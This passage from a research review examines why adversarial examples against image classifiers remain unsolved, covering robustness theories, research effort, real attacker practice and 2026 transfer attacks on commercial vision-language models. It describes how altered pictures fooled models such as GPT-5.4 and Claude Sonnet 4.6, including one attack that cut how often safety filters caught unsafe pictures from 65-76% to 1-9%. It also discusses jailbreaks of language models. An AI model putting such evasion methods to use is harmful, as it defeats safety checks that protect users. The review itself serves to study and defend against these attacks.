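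Real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replace the input dimension d with a smaller "effective dimension". For MNIST, this gives a minimum of one million to ten million weights for a robust network. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and kept rising until about three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust networks would need 10 billion to 100 billion weights, while the networks then in use had 100 million to one billion.

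They call this estimate highly speculative, and its main weakness is the effective dimension. One figure they cite for ImageNet is about 40, which would lower the minimum to about 560 million weights, within the range already in use. The theorem's constants matter too. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 on the smallest possible L. The number of weights depends on the square of L, so the proven minimum could be hundreds of thousands of times lower than n·d.

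The law also assumes that some labels are noisy and that the network fits even the noise, so it need not apply if training stops before then. It gives only a minimum size, so a network could be large enough and still not be robust. Nobody appears to have tried adversarial training on ImageNet at the suggested size. The largest of the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues used to generate their pictures has 198 million weights.

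### Features that share the same units

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) traces the fault to the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 features at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more by letting them overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Each active feature then sends a faint false signal to the others, and the network learns thresholds that suppress these signals.

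An attacker can make the false signals add up. Suppose 200 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each one adds only 0.005 to the target feature, but together they add 1. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic for pixels instead of features inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 tiny networks to store 100 features in 20 units. Superposition increased when features were present less often, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They then examined versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with four levels of robustness, using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features and should do worse when there is more superposition. The autoencoders did better on more robust networks. In the last stage of an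 ordinary network, clean pictures activated 126 features on average, and pictures altered with PGD activated 351.

Experiments on real networks have tested the link between superposition and robustness in only one direction, because nobody can yet reduce superposition directly in a network like ResNet-18 and see whether it becomes more robust. Even in the tiny networks, adversarial training improved robustness by more than the drop in superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis write that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is "fundamental and unavoidable", because the overlap lets a network behave like a much larger one. That follows for a network of a given size, but a big enough network could give every feature its own direction, so this too may be a matter of computing resources.

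### A "cat" category that fills the space of pictures

Salvatore and colleagues start from all the pictures that a network confidently assigns to a category, including those a person would not recognize as anything. For "cat", these are all the 32-by-32 pictures to which the network gives a probability of "cat" above 90%. To sample from this set, they fill a picture with random noise and adjust its pixels along the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

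They then measure how many dimensions the samples spread over. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the measure is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals ten if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest. It was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the natural pictures in a category. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural pictures.

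The team calls this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because the volume of a set usually grows exponentially with its dimension. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point, so a picture of a dog is never far from one that the network calls a cat. The mismatch also appeared in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. The set of pictures it matched to a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

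The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all of them from RobustBench, and found a clear correlation between greater robustness and fewer dimensions. Random pictures were also farther from the sets with fewer dimensions. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions on average. For a few categories the number was much lower, such as 80 for deer in one network, and some of the samples for those categories looked like real animals.

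It is less clear that the dimension causes the fault. The sampling starts from noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. An ordinary network becomes confident after a small change, so its samples are still mostly noise and almost certain to score near the maximum. The high score is therefore partly another sign that the network is easy to fool from any starting point. The 90% threshold also selects more extreme samples from robust networks, which typically give correctly classified test pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%, than from ordinary networks, which often exceed 95%. The comparison with people uses photographs, although a person would also recognise a cat in a cartoon or a sketch.

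### How far people share the fault

People are susceptible to adversarial examples too, although several arguments above treat human vision as proof that robust classification is possible. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that pictures altered to fool several networks influenced people who saw them for only a fraction of a second. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo as evidence that pictures designed to control a robust network's response also affect people's judgements. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 scaling study, attacks on a very robust network sometimes changed what people saw.

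People and robust networks share some weak spots, but their categories still differ. Reznik and colleagues made pictures on which two of four robust networks gave opposite answers, then asked people to choose between those answers. Each network agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched one network and contradicted the other. But a network whose categories resembled people's would have scored much higher than the others, and none did. By contrast, the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Among 17 further networks, the more robust ones matched people no better than the less robust ones.

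An ordinary network has zero robustness at the standard perturbation budget. Even if people have weak spots that no one has found, they would be as vulnerable only if they were far less robust than they appear.

### Permanent limits and high costs

Only two of these explanations imply a permanent limit. The theorem on the cube limits every classifier, while the conflict between accuracy and robustness limits classifiers only where the features that survive an attack aren't enough to determine the correct label. Neither shows where the limit lies for real photographs, or that today's networks are near it. The 90% plateau in the CIFAR-10 scaling law is a forecast for one family of networks, so it doesn't establish a general limit.

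The other explanations imply that a fix requires more pictures, more weights, or a training method that stops networks from using fragile features. These requirements may add up, because a network that can't use fragile features needs to learn the remaining ones better, which plausibly takes more data, and storing them without overlap takes more units.

Of the proposed explanations, the shortage of training data is the most clearly linked to a better defence. A year after the 2018 paper, Schmidt helped write *Unlabeled data improves adversarial robustness*, which Gorton and Lewis list among the ways to ease the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues connect the same theory to the later success of synthetic pictures. Both methods still use adversarial training.

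None of the other explanations has yet produced a defence that works better than adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues needed an adversarially trained network to make their filtered pictures, and Gorton and Lewis had no direct way to reduce superposition in a full-sized network. Salvatore and colleagues propose training networks to have lower-dimensional categories, but they did not test any networks trained to do this.

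## How much effort went in and where it was aimed

The explanations above all depend on the problem being hard, but it could also have lasted because researchers did too little work on it or aimed at the wrong target. Researchers have written more than 16,000 papers on adversarial examples, but only a minority propose defences, and critics have argued since 2018 that most of those defences guard against attacks few people would bother to carry out.

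### Counting the papers

Carlini kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples posted to arXiv, the website where most machine-learning research first appears. A reading guide that Carlini (2018) last updated in November 2019 gives the total as more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Between those dates, researchers posted roughly 2,200 papers a year, or six a day.

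A group at Waseda University now continues the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, 226 of them from August, bringing the total to 16,503. The newer count is looser because the classifier includes any paper it scores as at least 40% likely to belong. Many recent entries are about language models, including ways to make a chatbot break its rules.

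Most papers on adversarial examples don't propose a defence. For their benchmark of AI agents, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and found just over 10,000 on adversarial examples, or about one in 60. They then used a language model to pick out 1,652 that might propose a defence. They preferred false alarms to missed papers, so the true number is probably lower. Many of the defences are near-duplicates. They mention dozens of variants of adversarial training whose differences don't matter to an attacker.

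Few of the defences have been thoroughly tested. RobustBench lists 186 robust models, some of them from the same paper, and its rules exclude whole types of defence. Independent re-tests are slow. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that four researchers spent two months breaking thirteen defences. At that rate, they would need about 21 years to re-test 1,652 defences.

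The field has also used little computing power compared with mainstream AI. Training the record CIFAR-10 network of 2024 took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Four years earlier, OpenAI had used about 3 × 10²³ to train its language model GPT-3, on the order of a hundred times as many.

### A competition and a military programme

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a public competition from July to October 2017 to speed up research on adversarial examples. The final round drew 107 defences and 156 attacks (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 new photographs, with ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and then ran the defences on the altered photographs. Attackers could not query the defences, so they had to make pictures that fooled other networks and hope the same pictures would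 fool the defences too.

The winning defence removed noise from each picture before classifying it. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% over all the attacks but fell to 11.8% against the one that worked best on it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. The organisers calculated worst-case scores only afterwards, so the competition rewarded teams for doing well against a typical attack, whereas a real attacker would choose the most effective one. The second-placed team used random resizing and padding, a defence that Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero accuracy four months later.

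DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a larger effort in 2019 called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), and published its call for proposals that February. In its description of the programme, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), DARPA wrote that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" about defences. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced in April 2020 that they would lead one of the teams.

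DARPA's *GARD* page doesn't give a budget, but Intel described its team's share as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that the agency had passed the program's results to the Pentagon's AI office.

GARD aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack. The products DARPA lists are mainly for testing: a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, a collection of photographs containing printed adversarial patches, and Google's teaching exercises, which Carlini and colleagues later gave to AI agents. DARPA also complained that robustness tests often rely on "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security".

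### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had made the same complaint in much more detail. They found that well over fifty recent defence papers used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small norm. Many of the papers justified this by appealing to security. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. The attackers they could imagine had other constraints:

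| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The content of a particular item | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| A payload | Sending spam that still carries its advertisement, or malware that still works |
| A normal appearance | Wearing a disguise that gets a banned person past both face recognition and guards |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

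People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture has an odd border. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because some blow down in the wind.

The standard norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes most pixel values and usually counts as large in any of these norms.

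Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the problem with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best defence on that dataset under the usual rules. They altered only background pixels that didn't touch the digit, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network and typically produced an error within six tries. People could still read the digits easily.

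Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Robust training can make this easier because it usually lowers accuracy on such pictures. On CIFAR-10, an attacker would need about 16 tries on average against the top model on RobustBench and about 200 against the best ordinary model.

### A deliberately simple problem

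Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2014 paper that established small changes to inputs as the standard test and the 2018 critique of that test. According to the critique, the earlier paper used these changes as a toy problem because they would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. In a note of his own, Goodfellow adds that work on the toy problem can still be useful basic research.

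Goodfellow also disagreed with the other critics about the test set attack. He thought the number of errors a model makes usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. Searching through ordinary pictures depends on luck, while the fast gradient sign method very often fools an undefended network in a single step. This seems right for an attacker who needs a particular picture misread, but one who would accept any error has less use for gradients.

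Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails the toy problem will fail realistic tests too. Some evidence also connects the toy problem to more ordinary failures. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Gilmer et al. (2019) argue from theory and experiments that errors on slightly altered pictures and errors on randomly corrupted ones have the same cause. Progress on one should therefore help with the other, and they suggest testing defences on noisy pictures as well, which takes much less computation.

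The original hope has mostly not come true. The long series of broken defences showed that the problem was not easy to evaluate, and the 2018 critique notes that the best solutions train directly on the kind of attack used in the test and don't seem to protect against other kinds. A better score may therefore do little for the security of a real product. But misdirected effort can't explain why the scores are still low, since most of these defences were meant specifically to stop small changes.

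### What attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared the research with practice. The team included people from Meta and the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence. Its evidence included 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors. On a poster about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues write that "actual attackers use simple tactics". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack.

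The same seems to hold for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't send it test queries. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit there. Attacks that rely only on a system's answers may also be weaker than reported. Papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

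This evidence is weaker than the slogan about gradients suggests. Successful attackers rarely publish their methods, and an altered file doesn't show how its maker found the alteration. Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. A classifier that fails under a gradient attack may fail under this one too, but more slowly. Attackers may also favour simple tactics just because they still work. If so, better defences against those tactics could push attackers towards more sophisticated methods.

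### What companies rely on

There is little public evidence on how many companies use adversarially trained classifiers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that the number of defences an organisation had in place depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to become a target.

Many companies would also have trouble adopting adversarial training on their own. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes interviews at 28 organisations, ten of which relied on machine-learning services from suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A customer who rents a finished classifier usually can't retrain it, so the supplier decides whether to use adversarial training.

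Companies can protect a system without making its classifier robust. Gilmer and colleagues note that security firms often assume a determined attacker could fool the malware detectors they deploy. The firms use these detectors against known malware from unsophisticated authors, or to decide which expert should examine a suspicious file. A social media company can ban someone the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture, which leaves little room for trial and error. A person can check the result when a mistake would be serious, as when a bank teller compares a cheque with the amount the machine read.

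These alternatives reduce what a company would gain from a robust classifier, and the known defences lower clean accuracy and lengthen training. Weak demand may have limited funding for a fix. But companies might have paid for a defence with smaller drawbacks if researchers had offered one, so the weak demand could be partly a result of the difficulty of the problem.

A fixed norm and perturbation budget give every paper a number to improve on. Gilmer and colleagues cite the volume of papers as a sign of how much such clear rules encourage further work. Academic researchers had less reason to check each other's results, because breaking a single defence earned little credit.

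### Random changes instead of the worst one

Some researchers have since changed the target from the worst permitted change to a typical one. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model still gives the right answer after a random change:

PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn at random within the budget.

This is appropriate for a camera with a noisy sensor, or for an attacker who makes one blind attempt. A product may only need to keep the risk of error acceptably low, and then a few remaining adversarial examples might not matter.

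*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 models and seven image datasets. The table shows three of them on CIFAR-10, all with the same small network, ResNet-18. Random changes of up to 0.03 of the brightness range are about the size of the usual 8/255 budget.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers kept, random changes up to 0.03 | Correct answers kept, random changes up to 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the training set |
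|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| On randomly altered pictures | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |

Adversarial training did best at both sizes of random change, although it is designed to resist the worst-case change. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest, as a "bold hypothesis", that separate methods for random changes may have little practical use. One hybrid method trains on attacked pictures chosen with random changes in mind. It reached 86.35% accuracy on clean pictures, higher than PGD training, but took more than five times as long.

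The comparison makes adversarial training look better than it is, because the benchmark counts only pictures that a network classified correctly before they were changed. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test pictures that a network gets right after a random change. At 0.03, that share is about 93% for both ordinary training and training on randomly altered pictures, but only 84% for adversarial training. At 0.12, it is 45% for ordinary training, 66% for training on randomly altered pictures and 80% for adversarial training. A company worried only about faint noise would therefore get higher accuracy without adversarial training, in a tenth of the training time.

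## 2021 to 2026: adversarial images against large general-purpose models

Many newer models accept any picture and answer questions about it in ordinary language, instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. They learn from far more pictures than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contains, but altered pictures can still fool them. In 2026, such pictures made leading commercial models describe something that wasn't there, although the highest success rates came from changes larger than the usual limit of 8/255.

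### CLIP and other image encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together. To classify a picture x, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the category k with the highest similarity

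cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)) = φ(x)·ψ(tₖ) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖ψ(tₖ)‖),

where φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and tₖ is the caption. *Robust CLIP* (2024) treats these similarities as the logits of an ordinary classifier, so the usual attacks apply. Salvatore and colleagues, who found that CLIP's categories fill nearly all of picture space, cite a 2021 demonstration by Fort that CLIP is vulnerable.

A weakness in an encoder can spread to the systems that developers build on it. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested this on DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on pictures without captions. They attacked it on four tasks, using PGD with a budget of only 3/255. Classification accuracy fell from 94.89% to zero, and a score for finding pictures of the same building fell from 84.46 to 0.46. The average error in estimating distances grew nearly twelvefold. Blurring the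 pictures, compressing them or removing their colour lowered classification accuracy by less than one point.

### Commercial models

Outsiders can't compute gradients through a commercial model, so they rely on attacks that transfer from public models. They choose a target picture, such as a person in bed with cats, and alter another, such as a butterfly, until several public encoders give the two similar embeddings. They ask the commercial model to describe the altered picture. This is much harder than attacking a model on RobustBench, where the attacker knows the weights and any wrong answer counts as a success.

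Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, built such an attack on three versions of CLIP and tried it on 24 models. A language model rated the similarity of each model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as successes. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models. Each altered picture took about four minutes to make on one consumer graphics card.

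Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, also looked for the parts of a picture that matter most to a model. They covered one patch at a time, recorded how the model's description changed, and concentrated the attack on the patches that changed it most. This took 121 queries and cost 15 to 21 cents per picture. When they queried a free public model instead of the target, the success rate at 16/255 was only four to six percentage points lower.

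| Model | Study | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Nie and colleagues | 52% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Nie and colleagues | 53% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nie and colleagues | 40% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Nie and colleagues | 59% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Nie and colleagues | 25% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 46% | 85% |
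| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 5% | 70% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the table. The figures may not hold for the newer models, and Nie and colleagues warn against treating a result for one version as a measurement of another.

Attack success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-5, 11% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who know what to look for can usually spot perturbations of 8/255, which is half the 16/255 budget. The low success rates at 4/255 are still weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker had no access to the models' gradients and had to produce one particular wrong description.

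Success rates also depend on the scoring rule. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted any similarity score of at least 0.3 as a success. With a threshold of 0.5, their rates at 16/255 fall from 97%, 85% and 70% to 69%, 59% and 31%. The looser threshold is defensible, since three people who judged 300 of the responses agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7% of the time, but because of it the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

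The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the different thresholds. Both teams also tested an older attack, M-Attack, on this model at 16/255. It succeeded 42.8% of the time in Nie and colleagues' test but only 9% in the other team's, even though the other team used the looser threshold. The teams may have used different encoders to build the attack, and the model behind the name may have changed between the tests.

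Some attacks succeeded only partly. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a vehicle. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called the picture a surreal edited image.

The team also tested whether the attack could get forbidden pictures past a filter. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since replaced, whether pictures were unsafe. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures caught from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. This test is closer to a real threat than most tests of small changes, although someone posting forbidden pictures, like someone streaming a pirated boxing match, wouldn't usually need to hide the alteration from people.

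### Protecting the encoder

The main defence is still adversarial training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists two alternatives for CLIP. One is to learn prompts that still match attacked pictures to the right labels, and the other is to correct for attacks while the model is in use, without further training.

*Robust CLIP* starts with CLIP's existing image encoder, φ₀, and trains a copy, φ, to give attacked pictures nearly the same embeddings as φ₀ gives the originals:

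min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ].

The training needs no labels. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, a developer can swap the encoder into a larger system without retraining the rest. One such system is LLaVA, an open model that passes CLIP's output to a language model.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA under attack at 4/255. On a standard set of questions about pictures, the ordinary version scored 0%, the one with the *Robust CLIP* encoder scored 23%, and a third, Delta2, scored 61%. Delta2's developers used adversarial training twice, first while CLIP learned from a huge collection of web pictures and again while LLaVA learned to follow instructions about pictures. They also trained with a budget of 8/255, compared with 2/255 for the *Robust CLIP* encoder, so the extra data doesn't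 account for the whole difference.

Adversarial training on web-scale data also helps ordinary classification. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 AdvXL network with about a billion weights, trained on about five billion examples. AutoAttack at 4/255 lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 83.9% to 71%, which is still nearly nine points above the robust accuracy of the best ImageNet model on RobustBench.

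*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that most methods for protecting CLIP neglect the text, and that the encoder becomes more robust when captions describe an object's properties as well as name it.

Denoising the picture first avoids retraining the encoder, but Belousov and colleagues found no good setting for it. With a lot of added noise, none of their attacks on DINOv2 worked, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94.89% to 80.60%, and errors in estimating distance grew by up to 57%. This result may overstate the protection, because their attack used one random draw of noise per step instead of averaging over many. With little noise, accuracy on ordinary pictures held up, but one attack not designed to counter the denoising still reduced accuracy to 2.2%.

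Simple filters help even less. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several on 50 altered pictures they sent to GPT-5. JPEG compression left the attack's success rate at 90% to 96%. Averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it from 94% to 56%, but the attack wasn't designed to withstand that filter.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes the company's o1 models harder to attack. On text tasks with clear rules, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The result was attractive because it required no adversarial training and longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers.

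Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures. The team tested a version of o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered in 2023 to fool Google's chatbot Bard. According to McDonald and colleagues, the longest reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. OpenAI has since replaced o1, but newer models show a similar pattern. Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent benefit. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test of 100 pictures, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 64% without extended reasoning and 60% with it, a difference that could be chance.

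McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the encoder still conveys enough of what is in the picture. They tested this by adversarially training the encoder of InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model. Longer reasoning barely improved the original model's robustness but clearly improved the protected model's. Given one attacked picture of a weevil, the protected model mentioned the beetle's distinctive snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

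They found the same pattern when they told the three versions of LLaVA to ignore any text in images, then used PGD at 16/255 to make the models repeat that text. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from succeeding. The instruction made the ordinary version easier to attack and had little effect on the version with the *Robust CLIP* encoder. For Delta2, it raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. Each figure averages only two runs, but the results suggest that reasoning and instructions can supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

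### Problems without a perturbation budget

In a 2024 talk that Zaremba and colleagues quote, Carlini said of adversarial machine learning that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That is too harsh a verdict on the CIFAR-10 work, which had raised the best robust accuracy from zero to over 70%. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper that Carlini co-wrote, argues that the outlook is worse for language models. Attackers can get all the leading ones to break their developers' safety rules, and the paper gives three reasons to think this problem is harder than that of small changes to pictures.

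Success is harder to define for attacks on these models than for attacks on classifiers, whose answers are right or wrong, because people disagree about whether a piece of text is harmful. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may change. Attacks on classifiers limit changes to the picture because editing a cat until it looks like a dog, and getting the answer "dog", proves nothing. A dangerous answer from a general-purpose model is a failure whatever the user typed. But without any limit, trivial cases count too, such as a model repeating a harmful passage that the user supplied.

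Strong attacks are harder to search for in text than in images, because text consists of separate symbols, which makes gradients much less useful. People still find better attacks than programs do. Without an automatic search for the worst case, developers can use adversarial training only against attacks they already know. Certificates don't help, because they require a precise description of what the attacker may do.

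Defences are harder to evaluate. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes and may be open to attack too. A model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe, so testers must also measure usefulness. Companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. The conflicting figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that some of these difficulties now affect research on images too, even when the norm and budget are fixed.

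Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. One is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. In reply, they accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even when nobody can measure it exactly, but they recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems to make scientific progress.

Another view is that safety rules are easier to enforce than correct classification. A classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole and never to a cat, while a language model only has to avoid certain answers altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless parts. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden behaviour from a model's internal activity, but similar detectors for altered images failed in 2017.

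Some developers would settle for making failures rare by surrounding the model with filters and keeping the details secret. According to the paper, this does protect users, but the secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding serious weaknesses.

Many people in the field point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the strongest ones. The paper's subtitle, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", therefore overstates its argument. Fewer successful attacks would still be progress for a company that faces mostly casual attackers, but would be much less meaningful where a single success could do serious harm.

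## What the record implies about how long fixes take

Rando and colleagues use the history of adversarial examples as a warning about language models. Other researchers have drawn a broader lesson from it, about any fault in AI that people notice before it does much harm. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers noticed the fault early. By the end of 2013 they knew that tiny changes could fool the best image classifiers, and the fault had not yet done any known harm.
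2. The problem was simple to state. A tiny change to a picture shouldn't change the classifier's answer.
3. A program could test any proposed fix by attacking it.
4. The problem attracted great effort, including more than 16,000 papers.
5. Thirteen years later, nobody has fixed it.
6. Therefore, early notice of a problem in AI does not ensure a fix in time.

Adversarial examples were noticed early and still haven't been fixed, which is enough to show that noticing a problem early doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Most people care about a stronger claim, that vaguer problems no program can test may well last even longer. The record supports this claim too, because adversarial examples are easy to define and test, yet the problem has lasted thirteen years despite the effort to fix it.

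### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Carlini made the stronger claim in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. A language model may refuse a dangerous request and then comply when the user rewords it. Like designers of robust classifiers, alignment researchers therefore face the difficulty of ensuring good behaviour in the worst case as well as in ordinary use.

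As a security specialist, Carlini was surprised by how easy it was to automate attacks on neural networks. People have to look for the bugs in an ordinary compiled program one by one, but gradient descent can find a network's weak spots automatically. As Carlini put it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Designers still kept publishing defences that failed. Carlini showed the audience one from a leading security conference that broke when a single character of the test code changed.

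Carlini also plotted the highest scores on CIFAR-10, because some people object that a field should be judged by its best work. In 2020 the trend pointed to about 90% by 2024, but progress then stalled. In RobustBench's figures, the record rose 6.5 points a year from 2017 to 2020, a rate that would have taken it to 90% by mid-2024. It was actually 73.71% then. Carlini's word "plateaued" is slightly too strong, since the record still rose by nearly eight points after 2020, about a third of the projected gain.

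Carlini expects alignment to be harder, mostly because harmful answers are hard to define and automated search works poorly on text, reasons that Rando and colleagues also give. Researchers would therefore have no reliable way to check the defences they publish. Carlini can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model.

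Carlini also conceded in the talk that text offers an attacker far fewer choices than an image does, so the underlying problem might be easier even if testing is harder. He conceded too that the original problem may have been too hard, because the attacker has full access to the model and can change every pixel. He advised choosing alignment problems that can be solved without solving adversarial examples first.

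Testing was somewhat harder than the argument implies. Running a gradient attack is easy, but the field went more than six years without a standard attack that gave reliable scores, and it still has none for detectors and purifiers. The problem was therefore harder too, which makes its persistence a little less surprising.

### Whether a fix will come in time

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the non-profit FAR.AI, Gleave and McLean asked whether a fix would come before transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their standard for "solved" is low, requiring only that attackers be unable in practice to cause a catastrophe. Attackers may still be able to trick a system into, say, giving them 10% more in a trade.

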